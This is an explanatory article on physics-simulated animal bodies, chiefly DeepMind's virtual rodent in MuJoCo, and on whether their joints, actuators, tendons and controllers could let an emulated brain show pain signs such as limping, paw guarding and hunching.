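# Simulated animal bodies and the pain behaviors they can express

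## Pain behaviors in animals and the parts of a simulated body

Neuroscientists and engineers build physics simulations of rats, mice, fruit flies and worms, with jointed bodies that fall, push against a floor and walk under simulated gravity. Artificial neural networks control most of these bodies, but a few projects connect the body to a model of a real nervous system instead. The most ambitious version of this approach is brain emulation, a computer model that copies the neurons and connections of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its activity. A veterinarian who suspects that a live rat is in pain looks at its gait, posture and facial expression. Someone checking an emulated animal for pain would probably start with the same signs, but could find them only if the simulated body had the parts needed to produce them.

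### Nociception, nocifensive behavior and pain

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, of the kind that goes with injury to the body or the threat of it. The person need not actually be injured, as long as the experience is like one that an injury would bring. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a task force arrived at this definition. The 1979 definition included pain "described in terms of" damage, but the task force dropped that phrase after critics objected that it favored those who can speak. According to the accompanying notes, an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal.

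Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it may occur without any felt pain. When a hot surface touches a rat's paw, specialized nerve endings in the skin turn the heat into electrical signals, which travel to the spinal cord and on to the brain. Any sensation of pain comes from how the brain processes these signals. According to Deuis, Dvorakova and Vetter (2017), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents*, Charles Sherrington coined the word "nociception" in the early 1900s to distinguish the bodily response from the sensation. Because of this distinction, they argue that researchers should rarely use the word "pain" when describing animals.

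A nocifensive behavior is a movement that a harmful stimulus triggers and that protects the body. Li, Bao and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, give paw withdrawal, licking, guarding and escape as examples. They also separate evoked pain, which an experimenter provokes with a filament or a heat source, from spontaneous pain, which continues with no outside trigger. An emulated animal can show an evoked sign only if signals from a touch on its body can reach its brain, whereas a spontaneous sign could start inside the brain model without working skin.

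None of these movements proves that an animal is in pain. Deuis and colleagues point out that every test in rodents measures behavior, from which researchers infer what the animal feels. An electric stimulus can cause a withdrawal reflex in an anesthetized animal, as Li and colleagues note, though the animal presumably feels nothing. When a rat lifts its foot after a touch, the experimenter has to judge whether the touch was aversive, whether it tickled, or whether the rat was about to groom or walk off anyway.

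Pain behaviors count as evidence mostly because they follow injuries and irritants that hurt people, and because painkillers reduce many of them. Drug developers use them to screen new compounds for this reason. Deuis and colleagues conclude that researchers must assume that a procedure painful to humans is painful to rodents unless there is evidence to the contrary. That argument rests partly on the similarity between rodent and human nervous systems. An accurate emulation of a rat's brain would share some of this similarity. How much it would share depends on whether copying the brain's activity is enough to produce experience, and behavior such as limping cannot settle that question.

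The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea wrote to the IASP task force that the 1979 definition of pain confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain. A simulated body is relevant almost entirely to the question of how to tell.

### The signs

An animal limps by putting less weight on a painful leg, or by putting weight on it for less time. According to Deuis and colleagues, a rodent with one sore hind paw stands on that paw for less time, swings it for longer, presses down less hard and leaves a smaller print. Examiners often grade limping by eye. In *PNA6, a Lactosyl Analogue of Angiotensin-(1-7), Reverses Pain Induced in Murine Models*, the scale for a leg with a bone tumor runs from 4 (normal use) to 0 (no use), with 3 for a limp, 2 for a limp with guarding and 1 for partial non-use. To limp, a simulated body needs hips, knees and ankles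 that can move differently on the left and right, and feet that bear weight on a floor.

Researchers disagree about whether a limp is spontaneous. The PNA6 study classifies limb use as a spontaneous behavior. *Sensory and sympathetic nerve fibers undergo sprouting and neuroma formation*, a study of arthritis in old mice, treats a limp as a response to a stimulus, because each step presses on the sore joint. If that view is right, an emulated mouse may need sensation from its foot or joints before it will limp.

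Paw guarding means holding a sore paw off the ground or shielding it from contact. In the PNA6 study, the mouse draws its hind paw fully up under the torso, and an examiner times this with a stopwatch. In the arthritis study, guarding is measured as the time the paw is in the air while the mouse is not walking, and two seconds or more in a two-minute observation is taken to suggest pain. Both studies distinguish guarding from flinching, a quick flick of the foot. To guard a paw, the animal needs enough bend at the hip and knee to retract it and must balance on its other three feet.

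In muscle guarding, an animal tenses the muscles around a painful part to keep it stiff, which has little in common with paw guarding except the name. Rats contract their abdominal muscles after abdominal surgery, and according to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, researchers have reported the same in mice and rabbits. Older manuals use "guarding" even more loosely. In the table of acute pain signs in the National Research Council's *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals* (1992), the term covers any attempt to protect a part, move away or bite.

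Muscle guarding is awkward to simulate because it can stiffen a joint without moving it. Suppose a flexor and an extensor pull on opposite sides of a joint, each at distance r from its axis. The net torque on the joint is r × (flexor force − extensor force). Whether both muscles pull with 0.1 newtons or both pull with 1 newton, the net torque is zero and the joint rests at the same angle. At 1 newton, however, the joint is much harder to bend because active muscle resists stretching. An observer would have to press on the animal or measure its muscle activity to notice. A torque actuator, a motor that turns the joint directly, produces only the net torque, which is zero in both cases. A fast controller could imitate the stiffness by pushing back against every disturbance, but the stiffness would then come from the control program rather than the simulated body.

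A hunched posture involves the spine and neck. *Rat Experimental Model of Myocardial Ischemia/Reperfusion Injury* distinguishes a "crouch hunch", with the head low and the back partly arched, from a "crouch curl", in which the rat tucks its head between its forelimbs until its eyes and snout disappear. The observer counted such behavior only if it lasted several minutes, which is sensible because hunching is among the least specific signs of pain. *Neurological and behavioral abnormalities, ventricular dilatation, altered cellular functions, inflammation*, a study of a parasitic infection in mice, treats hunching as a sign of illness but warns that healthy rodents often hunch when they are quiet. A simulated body can at least attempt the posture if it has several joints along its back, but not if its trunk is a single block.

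Writhing is a response to abdominal pain, which experimenters usually provoke by injecting dilute acetic acid into the belly. The body parts a simulated animal needs in order to writhe depend on the definition. *Pharmacological sensitivity of reflexive and nonreflexive outcomes* defines a writhe as a contraction of the abdominal muscles together with a lengthening of the body and an extension of the hind limbs. *Acute Administration of Desformylflustrabromine Relieves Chemically Induced Pain in CD-1 Mice* defines it as arching of the back, rotation of the pelvis "and/or" hind limb extension. A simulated mouse with no abdominal muscles could not meet the first definition but might meet the second by extending its hind legs. Reports of whether a simulated mouse writhed therefore need to state the definition used.

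Facial action units are single changes in the face, such as narrowed eyes, that a trained observer can score. In mice they also include a bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ears pulled back and apart, and a shift in the whiskers. A grimace scale adds up the scores from images. Small muscles under the skin make these movements without moving the skull. To show them, a simulated body needs eyelids, ears and whiskers that move, and cheeks and a nose whose surface can change shape.

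Escape is the clearest sign on the list. *Deconstruction of a spino-brain-spinal cord circuit drives chronic mechanical pain* reports that mice accelerated away from a filament or reared toward the openings of their chamber. It classes these escape responses, along with deliberate lifting and licking of the paw, as having an emotional and motivational side. Almost any body that can walk or crawl can escape, and escape also carries over to other species better than the other signs do. A fly could in principle favor one of its six legs, but its hard outer skeleton has no cheeks to bulge. A worm has no limbs, and escape is the only behavior on the list with an obvious counterpart in worms.

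People who use these signs daily treat no single one as decisive. The Canadian scientists and veterinarians who took part in *Pain Management for Animals Used in Science* named hunching, writhing, facial expression and impaired movement among their cues, but acknowledged that such cues can be unreliable and are sometimes caused by stress or distress. The table lists what a body needs in order to show each sign.

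| Sign | Joints and moving parts | Source of force | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limping | Hip, knee and ankle, independent on each side | Motors or muscles | Feet that bear load |
| Paw guarding | Deep bend at hip and knee | Motors or muscles | Three other feet that bear load |
| Muscle guarding | The joints around the sore part | Opposing muscles | Something to press against |
| Hunched posture | Several spine joints and a neck | Motors or muscles | None |
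| Writhing | Spine, pelvis and hind legs | Abdominal muscles, on the strict definition | A belly that can tighten |
| Facial action units | Eyelids, ears, whiskers | Facial muscles or a stand-in | Face that changes shape |
| Escape | Whatever the animal moves with | Motors or muscles | Contact with the ground |

### How a simulator represents a body

Many of the simulated animals run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that Google DeepMind acquired in 2021 and released as open source in 2022. Google DeepMind's *Overview* describes the parts that users assemble into a body.

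To build the left hind leg of a hypothetical rat, a modeler starts with the trunk, a rigid segment with a mass, and gives it a "free" joint, which lets it move in three directions and turn about three axes. A ball joint at the hip connects the thigh to the trunk and adds three degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Hinges at the knee and ankle add one each, so the leg has five. Each segment is attached to a parent, forming a chain from trunk to thigh to shank to foot, so turning the hip moves the whole leg.

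In MuJoCo, a body segment can move relative to its parent only if the modeler puts a joint between them. Otherwise, the engine welds the two together. If the invented rat's toes are a separate segment with no joint, or just part of the foot's shape, its brain cannot curl them. Many bodies lack some movement because the person who built them was studying something else and left out the joint. Each joint can also have limits, and the engine applies a force against movement beyond them.

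Segments have no shape, so the modeler attaches simple solids to them, such as capsules, boxes and ellipsoids. The engine uses these solids to detect when the foot meets the floor and to calculate the contact force. The modeler can also cover the solids with a skin that bends smoothly as the segments move, but the skin is only for display and doesn't affect the physics. This is less of a problem for a grimace, since observers score faces from pictures. However, if the skin of the face covers only one rigid skull segment, nothing underneath can change its shape. MuJoCo also offers deformable elements that collide and transmit force. A modeler could use them to build a soft belly or cheek, though this would add many more moving parts.

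Actuators apply force to the body when the controller commands them. The simplest way to drive the leg is with five torque actuators, one for each degree of freedom. Muscles can be used instead, commonly the standard Hill-type model, in which force depends on activation, length and speed of shortening. A simulated muscle pulls along a tendon that runs past the joint, and its activation builds up and dies away over time. According to *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), muscle-driven bodies are less common because modelers have to locate where each muscle attaches and tune its strength, and those values are hard to measure in an animal. Tendons can also link several joints to one actuator, as they do in the spine, neck and tail of the virtual rat in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019). The controller then needs fewer separate commands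 than there are joints.

The controller is the program or network that turns goals or brain signals into commands for the actuators. It sends a command to each of the five motors in the leg. The engine converts these commands into torques, adds gravity and the force of the floor on the foot, calculates each segment's acceleration, and advances the body by one small time step. It then computes the sensor readings for the new position, such as the knee's angle, the hip's speed, and the pressure under the foot. The controller uses these readings to compute its next commands, and the cycle repeats.

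The engine does not use the sensor readings. Google DeepMind states that it supplies them for the user's own computations. If a simulated rat steps on a tack, the pressure reading under its foot jumps, but the reading has no effect until a controller or a brain model reads it. The rat's body segments also do not bruise or burn. To simulate nociception, the user has to decide which readings count as harmful and write the rule that passes them to the brain model.

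A simulated rat guards a hind paw by holding it off the floor. If the rat weighs 0.3 kilograms, the floor must push up with about 2.9 newtons in total when it stands still. With the left hind foot raised, the other three feet must carry all of this load, and the rat's center of mass must lie above the triangle they form, or the rat tips over. It therefore has to shift its trunk before the foot leaves the floor. If the controller can bend the hip and knee but cannot shift the trunk, the rat will lift the paw for an instant and then put it down or fall, and an examiner timing the behavior would not record guarding.

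### Three conditions for a visible sign

A brain model can show a sign of pain through a simulated body only if three things hold:

1. The body can take the posture. It has the joints, the range of motion, the strength and, where the sign needs them, the muscles or the movable skin.
2. The controller can command the posture. Some input to the controller makes it produce the movement and hold it.
3. The brain model's signals reach the controller. Activity that would cause the sign in a live animal arrives at an input that the controller uses.

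Each can fail while the other two hold. To illustrate, three hypothetical versions of the rat have the same emulated brain, with the same activity that would make a live rat hold up a sore left hind paw.

The first simulated rat's knee cannot bend far enough to lift the paw off the floor, because its builder set the knee's limit from recordings of walking, in which the knee never bends far. The paw stays down even though the brain model sends its signal, the controller passes on the right command and the motors pull.

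The second rat's knee can bend fully, but its controller learned only to walk and accepts only two inputs, speed and direction. When the brain model sends a pain signal through these inputs, the closest response the controller can produce is to slow the rat until it stands still on all four feet.

The third rat has the good knee and a better controller, which lifts and holds any paw when an engineer types the instruction. The builders connected the brain model to the controller through a small set of neurons chosen because they affect speed and turning. The neurons that would signal a paw to lift aren't connected to anything outside the brain model, and the rat walks normally.

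An observer sees no paw guarding in any of the three animals, although they all have the same brain activity, which would produce paw guarding in a live rat. Watching them for longer would not change this.

A modeler can check the conditions one at a time, starting with the simplest possible fault. To test the body without a brain model, the modeler sets the joint angles by hand to the posture in question and sees whether the joint limits permit it and whether the actuators can hold it against gravity. To test the controller, the modeler again leaves out the brain model and feeds in as wide a range of inputs as possible, looking for any that produces the posture. This search can show that the controller can make the movement more easily than it can show that it can't, since an untried input might still work. To test the connection, the modeler stimulates the neurons that would drive the behavior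 in a live animal and checks whether the controller's input changes. With a real nervous system this is often the hardest check, because the modeler has to know which neurons those are.

Each pain sign has to be checked separately. A body with torque actuators may pass all three checks for paw guarding but fail the first for muscle guarding, even though both involve the same leg. The underlying difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is that many combinations of muscle activation and joint torque produce the same movement. Training a controller to reproduce recorded movement therefore doesn't favor the combination in which opposing muscles brace against each other, unless the training also rewards bracing.

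Even when a simulated body can show a sign of pain, the sign may appear for other reasons. A simulated rat may limp because the motor in one knee is weak, or because its builder gave one foot the wrong friction. MuJoCo's contacts are soft by design, and Google DeepMind warns that a foot under load will slip gradually unless the user adjusts the settings. A rat whose left hind foot slides a little at each step might shorten its stance on that side, and its gait scores would look much like those of an animal in pain. To check for this, researchers can run the same body and controller with the brain model disconnected, or with its nociceptive input switched off, and see whether the limp remains.

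## The virtual rodent: limping, paw guarding and hunched posture

Merel and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard built a simulated rat to study how an artificial neural network controls a body, and several research groups now use it. They trained a single network to run along a corridor with gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a bowl-shaped valley and tap a ball twice with a forepaw. None of these tasks involves pain, but the rat has four jointed legs and a segmented back, so it could in principle limp, hold up a paw or hunch. How well it could do each depends on a few details of its construction.

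### Building the rat from measurements

To get the proportions right, the team dissected two female Long-Evans rats, a common laboratory strain, and weighed the parts. The rats averaged 291 grams, of which the torso made up 181.5 grams, the head 26, each hind leg 23.5, each foreleg 12.5 and the tail 9. The team also measured limb and trunk lengths with calipers, mostly over the skin of anesthetized rats. On the right hind leg, the thigh averaged about 33 millimeters, the shin 37, and the foot from ankle to toe 37.

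One rat seems to appear twice in the length table, measured first over the skin and a day later on its dissected bones, which gives some idea of how well the two methods agree. Its left shin was 36.3 millimeters over the skin and 34.1 on the bone. The distance from its head to its sacrum, the part of the spine that joins the pelvis, was 126 millimeters over the skin and 141 on the bone. The simulated rat's legs are therefore based on more reliable measurements than its back, and the uncertainty about the back matters more for hunching than for limping.

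The tables cover only masses and lengths, so the builders had to find another way to set how far each joint bends and how hard each motor can push.

The skeleton in the published pictures is a reference that takes no part in the simulation, and the skin is cosmetic. The skin can mislead anyone scoring posture from video, because it curves smoothly over the back however few joints lie underneath. An examiner would also need the joint angles to tell how the spine is bending.

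The rat's controller receives the angle and speed of each joint, the length and speed of each tendon, the positions of the head and paws relative to the pelvis, the upward direction, and 64 × 64 pixel images from a camera on the head. It also receives contact signals from touch sensors in the paws. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the rat has far fewer touch sensors and actuators than a live one, and no sense of smell or feeling in its whiskers. The paw sensors matter most for pain signs because they can show how the rat distributes its weight.

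### Seventy-four numbers and 38 actuators

Zhang and colleagues, who reuse this body, count 74 degrees of freedom in it. Three numbers give the rat's position, four its orientation, and 67 its joint angles. The four orientation numbers form a quaternion, which describes a rotation without the problems that three angles have at certain orientations. Their squares must add up to 1, so three of them determine the fourth except for its sign. The rat therefore strictly has 3 + 3 + 67 = 73 degrees of freedom.

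The virtual rodent has only 38 actuators, which leaves 35 ways of moving without an actuator of their own. Six of these are the position and orientation of the whole body, which have no actuator because an animal has no motor attached to the world. The rat can raise, tilt or shift its trunk only by pushing on the floor with its feet, so its legs have to keep it balanced whenever it takes weight off a paw.

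The other 29 are joint angles. The joints of the tail, spine and neck share tendons, and if every other joint has its own motor, the number of joints these tendons move must exceed the number of tendons by 29. The published totals do not determine how many tendons there are, but eight, for instance, would have to move 37 joints, leaving 30 actuators for everything else. A handful of commands would then control most of the body's flexibility along its midline.

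*A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* uses the same rat but describes it as having 67 bones. That is probably the number of joint angles. Joint angles and bones don't match one to one. For example, a hip that turns about three axes has three angles but attaches only one thigh. The study gives the rat's output as 38 torques, which agrees with the other accounts.

A live rat's spine has many more segments than the simulated one. Carolina Biological Supply's *Rat Skeleton* (2020), a teaching chart, shows 7 vertebrae in the neck, 13 in the chest, 6 in the lower back, 3 in the sacrum and 28 to 30 in the tail. If each of the 26 vertebrae ahead of the sacrum could bend, tilt and twist against the next, the neck and back alone would need 78 joint angles, more than the simulated rat has in its whole body. Many of these joints move very little in a live rat, so the loss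 is smaller than the count suggests, but the simulated trunk can still only approximate the curve of a real one.

The head matters less for these behaviors. The team weighed the jaw (3.6 grams) separately from the skull (22 grams), and a hinge between the two would let the rat gape or bite. A user can check whether the jaw moves by looking in the model file for a jaw joint and an actuator that drives it. A moving jaw would not help with limping, guarding or hunching, and it would not replace the small facial muscles that produce a grimace.

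The body was meant for release in dm_control, DeepMind's public collection of simulated bodies and tasks. EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Locomotion* describes a version for running many copies at once. In that version, the controller sends 38 numbers between −1 and 1 every 0.02 seconds, and each attempt at a task ends after 20 or 30 seconds. Both timings matter for scoring pain signs in this rat.

### Limping and weight bearing

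A common test of a standing rat uses two small scales. The rat rests its forepaws on a slope and stands with one hind paw on each scale, and the instrument averages the two readings over a few seconds. The experimenter then calculates how much of the load on the hind paws falls on the injured side:

weight-bearing ratio = injured / (injured + other)

If the injured paw presses down with 60 grams and the other with 90, the ratio is 60 / 150, or 40%. A healthy rat scores close to 50%, because it puts about equal weight on both sides.

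The same number is easy to get from the simulator without building any scales, because a touch sensor in each paw measures the load on that paw in newtons. Loads of 60 and 90 grams become 0.59 and 0.88 newtons, and the ratio is still 40% because the conversion factor cancels. This works as long as nobody has switched off the paws' contacts to make the simulation run faster. The version that Zhang and colleagues use has force, torque and touch sensors on all four paws and on the skull, so it can also measure the load on the forepaws, which the two-scale test doesn't measure.

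The extra readings are useful because a rat can reach 40% in more than one way. Suppose it weighs 290 grams, with 150 grams on the hind paws and 140 on the forepaws, and its left and right feet are 40 millimeters apart. It can spare the left hind paw by leaning to the right. To lower the ratio from 50% to 40%, it has to move its center of mass 4 millimeters, a tenth of the distance between its feet.

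The rat can also keep its trunk where it is and push harder with one diagonal pair of legs, the right hind and the left fore. When the rat stands still, the loads on its four feet only have to add up to its weight and balance it from left to right and from front to back. These three conditions leave one quantity free, which the rat can change through the torques in its legs. The table shows the loads in each case, in grams.

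| Stance | Left hind (sore) | Right hind | Left fore | Right fore | Hind-paw ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 75 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| Leaning right by 4 mm | 60 | 90 | 56 | 84 | 40% |
| Pressing on the diagonal | 60 | 90 | 85 | 55 | 40% |

An experimenter who weighed only the hind paws could not tell the last two stances apart, but in the simulator the load on the forepaws distinguishes them. The simulated rat can adopt either stance because both need only small changes in leg torque and its left and right legs have separate motors.

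The ratio can also miss pain when both hind paws are sore. A rat may shift its weight onto its forepaws and still score 50%, because the load on both hind paws falls together. For an emulated rat, it would be sensible to record the force on each of its four paws and compare these with the same rat's forces before the injury.

The timing of a walking rat's steps matters as well. Many laboratories let the animal cross a glass plate lit from its edge. Light escapes wherever a paw touches the glass, so a camera underneath records where and when each foot lands. From the images, researchers can measure all four things that Deuis and colleagues list as changing when a hind paw is sore: time on the ground, time in the air, pressure and print size.

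Three of these four changes carry over to the simulated rat. A step begins when the force under the paw rises above zero and ends when it returns to zero. Suppose a healthy hind paw stays down for 260 milliseconds of a 400-millisecond stride, or 65% of the time. If an injury reduces this to 200 milliseconds, or 50%, the rat is limping by the usual definition. A smaller paw print would mean little, because the simulated paw consists of rigid solids that touch the floor at a few points and do not spread under load as a soft paw does.

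The controller sends commands only every 20 milliseconds, which limits how finely it can control a limp. Merel and colleagues found that the virtual rat gallops at 4 to 5 strides per second, the same rate as live rats. Each stride therefore lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and gets 10 to 12 commands. The controller can time a footfall only to within about a tenth of a stride, unless it plans ahead and lets the leg's own motion determine when the paw lands. In a slow walk, 20 milliseconds is a much smaller fraction of the stride. The physics engine updates more often than the controller, and recording paw forces at that faster rate would keep small differences between the left and right legs from being lost.

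The paw sensors can also miss part of the load. Over a whole number of steady strides, the upward forces on the rat must average its weight, about 2.85 newtons for 291 grams. If the four paw readings together average well below that, another part of the body is resting on the floor, possibly the belly or the tail, which have no touch sensors. A rat that drags its belly may take weight off a sore leg without the usual signs of a limp, and the low paw total is the easiest way to detect this.

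A limp in the virtual rat can be read as a response to injury only if the uninjured rat walks evenly, but the measurements used to build its body differ between left and right. The left shin averages 40.4 millimeters in the length table and the right 37.2. Much of the gap comes from one rat whose left shin was recorded as 49.2 millimeters and its right as 37.9, which looks more like a measurement error than a real difference between its legs. In the weight table, the left shin averages 9 grams and the right 5.5. A model built directly from these averages would have one leg longer and heavier than the other, and it might limp without any injury. Averaging the two sides would avoid this, and a user can check whether the builder did so by comparing the two legs in the model file.

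Another useful test is to feed the brain model the harmful signal from the left hind paw, record the gait, and then repeat the run with the signal from the right hind paw. If the injury signal causes the limp, the limp should move to the right leg. If the rat still limps on the left, the cause lies in the body, the floor or the controller.

The virtual rat's body allows a limp. The hips, knees and ankles on the two sides move separately, the feet carry load, and the gait is regular enough for a change to show. Zhang and colleagues recorded the angles of the left and right hips and knees over 18 bouts of walking, and the simulated legs closely followed the angles fitted to live rats through the whole cycle. This doesn't prove that the rat can walk unevenly, but an uneven gait mostly needs smaller forces on one leg and slightly larger ones on the others. But the network that controls the rat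 may not produce a limp. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to drive the rat by imitating freely moving animals, and such a network is unlikely to limp if the animals it copies do not.

### Paw guarding

Pain researchers have a standard way to score guarding after surgery on the foot. In the 1990s, Timothy Brennan and colleagues introduced a model of postoperative pain in which they cut the sole of one hind paw in an anesthetized rat, through the skin and into the muscle, and closed the wound. The rat later stands on a mesh floor, and an observer watches both hind paws for one minute out of every five over an hour. For each minute the observer gives each paw a score according to its position for most of that time:

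- 0 if the wound presses on the mesh hard enough to blanch or distort the skin
- 1 if the wound touches the mesh without blanching or distorting
- 2 if the paw is completely off the mesh

The observer adds up each paw's twelve scores, for a total between 0 and 24, and subtracts the uninjured paw's total from the injured paw's. If the injured paw scored 2 in eight of the minutes, 1 in three and 0 in one, its total would be 19. If the other paw scored 1 once and 0 otherwise, the guarding score would be 19 − 1 = 18. The subtraction corrects for the paw lifting that any rat does while it shifts about or grooms.

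The simulated rat can score a 2 for a given minute only if it can hold a hind paw off the floor for most of that minute, which depends on its joint flexibility, strength and balance.

The bend can be worked out roughly from the measured lengths. If F is the length of the thigh, T the length of the shin and k the angle at the knee, the distance d from hip to ankle follows from the law of cosines:

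d² = F² + T² − 2FT cos k

The thigh is 33 millimeters long and the shin is 37, so closing the knee angle from 90 to 60 degrees shortens the distance between hip and ankle from 49.6 millimeters to 35.2. If the hip turns to keep the ankle underneath it, the ankle rises by about 14 millimeters, which is plenty to clear a flat floor as long as the ankle also bends. The foot is 37 millimeters long, so its toes would still reach the floor if it hung straight down from the raised ankle.

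The simulated rat can walk, so it can lift each hind paw off the floor for a moment. Guarding like that in the PNA6 study, with the paw drawn up under the torso, needs a deeper knee bend. At a knee angle of 45 degrees, the ankle would be only 27 millimeters from the hip. Walking seldom bends the knee that far, so only a test of the joint limits can confirm that the model allows it.

Strength is less of a worry. Merel and colleagues list rearing, in which the rat stands on its hind legs, among the movements that appeared in the trained rat. Each hind leg then carries half of the body, about 145 grams. If a rat on all fours has its center of mass halfway between its forepaws and hind paws, the hind paws together also carry half of its weight. When it lifts one of them, the other has to carry that whole half, which is the same load as in rearing. A leg that can hold the rat up while it rears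 ought to manage a guarding stance too, although the knee and hip may be at different angles, which changes the torque each joint needs. The motors also don't tire, so the simulated rat would not need to change position now and then to rest its good leg, as a live rat presumably would.

A guarding rat could most easily fail by losing its balance. If its four feet are the corners of a rectangle and its center of mass is above the middle, lifting the left hind paw leaves a triangle of feet whose long edge runs from the left forepaw to the right hind paw. That edge is a diagonal of the rectangle, so it passes directly under the center of mass, and the rat is on the verge of tipping towards its raised paw.

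A small shift of the trunk makes the stance safe, and a shift to the right helps more than an equal shift forward. If the feet are 30 millimeters apart from left to right and 90 millimeters apart from front to back, moving the trunk 5 millimeters to the right puts the center of mass 4.7 millimeters inside the edge of support, while moving it 5 millimeters forward puts it only 1.6 millimeters inside. To move right, the rat pushes off with its left legs before it raises the paw, and nothing in the simulated body prevents this.

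None of the four tasks in the original study required the rat to stand still on three legs. In the two-tap task, the rat had to touch a ball with a forepaw and touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. The two networks that the team examined closely did this by rearing or by making a spinning jump to reach the ball. These movements show that the rat can lift its forepaws, but they are little evidence that it can stand still on three feet, because neither requires that kind of balance.

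The difference between 0 and 1 on the Brennan scale depends on whether the mesh blanches the skin around the wound, but the simulated skin has no blood and does not press on anything. The modeler can use force instead, for example by giving a 0 when the load on the wounded area exceeds some threshold and a 1 when it is lighter. Because the choice of threshold affects the score, it would be reasonable to base it on the force at which the skin of live rats starts to blanch.

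The location of the force matters too. A rat with a wound near its heel may stand on its toes, and a touch sensor that adds up all the force under the paw would record a load even though the wound is off the floor. The engine computes the position of each contact between paw and floor, so the modeler can count only the contacts within the wounded area. Without this step, a rat on tiptoe would score 0, the same as one standing on its wound.

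The last obstacle is the time limit. In the EnvPool version of the rat's tasks, a run ends after at most 20 or 30 seconds, but a single observation takes one minute. The full test lasts an hour and would take 180,000 consecutive commands. An examiner who ran only the standard tasks could not complete one row of the score sheet, and a low total would reflect the length of the run. The time limit is easy to remove, but keeping the rat upright for an hour may be difficult.

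The virtual rodent's body can probably guard a paw lightly, resting it on the floor with almost no weight on it, or hold the paw raised. It is uncertain whether the body can tuck the paw deeply until someone tests the knee and hip limits.

### Hunched posture and shared tendons

The simulated rat's legs have separate motors, but its back does not, so hunching depends on a part of the design that matters little for limping and guarding. In the early 2000s, John Roughan and Paul Flecknell filmed rats after abdominal surgery and identified a small set of actions that become more frequent after the operation and less frequent after a painkiller. These include writhing, staggering and a brief, cat-like arching of the back. Observers count how often the rat arches this way, and each arch is much briefer than the crouch hunch and crouch curl in the heart-injury study.

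A simulated spine with its own motor at every joint could take any of these shapes within its limits. A shared tendon rules some of them out, as a simple case shows. A test model for the MuJoCo engine, which Hugging Face hosts, has one tendon that joins two hinges, each with a coefficient of 1, and one motor that pulls on the tendon with a gear of 100. The torque on each joint is its coefficient times the force in the tendon:

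torque on joint i = cᵢ × f

A command of 1 produces a force of 100, and so a torque of 100 on each hinge. A command of 0.5 produces a torque of 50 on each. The controller cannot apply a torque of 100 to one hinge and none to the other, or turn the two hinges in opposite directions, because the coefficients the modeler wrote into the file set the pattern of torques. The controller can only scale that pattern or reverse its sign.

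Merel and colleagues say that their rat uses spatial tendons, which run through points on the body. The coefficient is the distance between the tendon and the joint's axis. This distance can change as the back bends, so the pattern of torques may vary slightly between postures. The controller still cannot choose the pattern, because the posture determines it.

With three joints in the back, each combination of torques is a point in three-dimensional space. Three separate motors can produce any combination in a box around the origin, while one shared tendon can produce only those along a line. Adding a second tendon with a different pattern of torques across the joints would expand that line to part of a plane. The number of different up-and-down tendons therefore determines how many independent up-and-down curves the rat can make with its back.

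The tendon applies torques in a fixed pattern, but the angle at each joint also depends on its stiffness, on gravity and on how the legs push. If the joints are equally stiff, the coefficients are equal and nothing else acts on the back, pulling the tendon bends all three joints equally, say 5 degrees each, and pulling twice as hard bends them 10 degrees each. The rat can then deepen or flatten a smooth arch, but it cannot bend the upper joint 15 degrees while the other two stay straight, or arch its lower back while it hollows its upper back.

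The rat can still arch its back, but gravity will make the arch somewhat flat on top. The trunk can be modeled as a beam resting on the shoulders and hips, 80 millimeters apart, with the torso's 181.5 grams spread evenly along it. Keeping the beam from sagging takes 17.8 millinewton-meters of torque at a joint in the middle and 13.4 at joints a quarter of the way in from each end. If one tendon applies the same torque to all three joints and is just strong enough to hold the middle straight, the outer joints receive 4.4 more than they need. They bend upwards until their own stiffness stops them, while the middle stays flat. A stronger pull also bends the middle upwards, but the surplus at the outer joints is always 4.4 larger.

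The builder could correct for this by choosing larger coefficients in the middle. The legs can also help, because when a standing rat presses its forefeet and hind feet apart, the floor pushes back towards the middle and the back tends to rise. A modeler who wants a particular hunch should therefore test the back and legs together, since pulling on the back tendon while the rat hangs in mid-air would not correctly predict its posture on the floor.

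Of the hunched postures that observers score in live rats, the cat-like arch should be the easiest for the virtual rodent to produce. The whole back rises and falls together, so the arch needs only one pattern at varying strength. An observer counting arches as Roughan and Flecknell did would only need to see the back go up and come down again, and the simulated back can do that if its range of motion is wide enough.

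The crouch hunch also requires the head to drop. If the neck and back have separate tendons, the controller can bend them independently. If one tendon bent both, the posture would still look like a hunch, but the rat could not lower its head to sniff the floor without arching its back.

The crouch curl requires much more, because the head has to end up between the forelimbs. The skulls of the measured rats averaged 55 millimeters long, so the neck has to fold a long, rigid block back towards the chest, and the shoulders have to make room for it. The model can reach this posture only if its neck joints bend far enough and the solids of the head and forelegs don't collide first.

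The virtual rodent's body comes fairly close to some rounded postures of live rats. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to recordings that included walking, rearing and grooming, and a grooming rat usually sits with its back rounded and its head bent towards its forepaws. They adjusted only the joint angles, without using the body's motors, and matched the recorded positions of 23 points on the rats with a median error of about 5 millimeters.

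However, an error of 5 millimeters is large compared with the height of a hunch. The distance from the chest to the sacrum averaged 68 millimeters in the measured rats. If a stretch of spine that long bent evenly through a total of 30 degrees, its middle would rise only 4.4 millimeters above a straight line between its ends. At 60 degrees, it would rise 8.7 millimeters. A mild hunch could therefore be smaller than the typical fitting error, and a body that failed to show it would still fit the recordings about as well as one that did. Only a marked hunch would clearly exceed the error. The median error also covers the whole body, so the back could fit better or worse than the rest.

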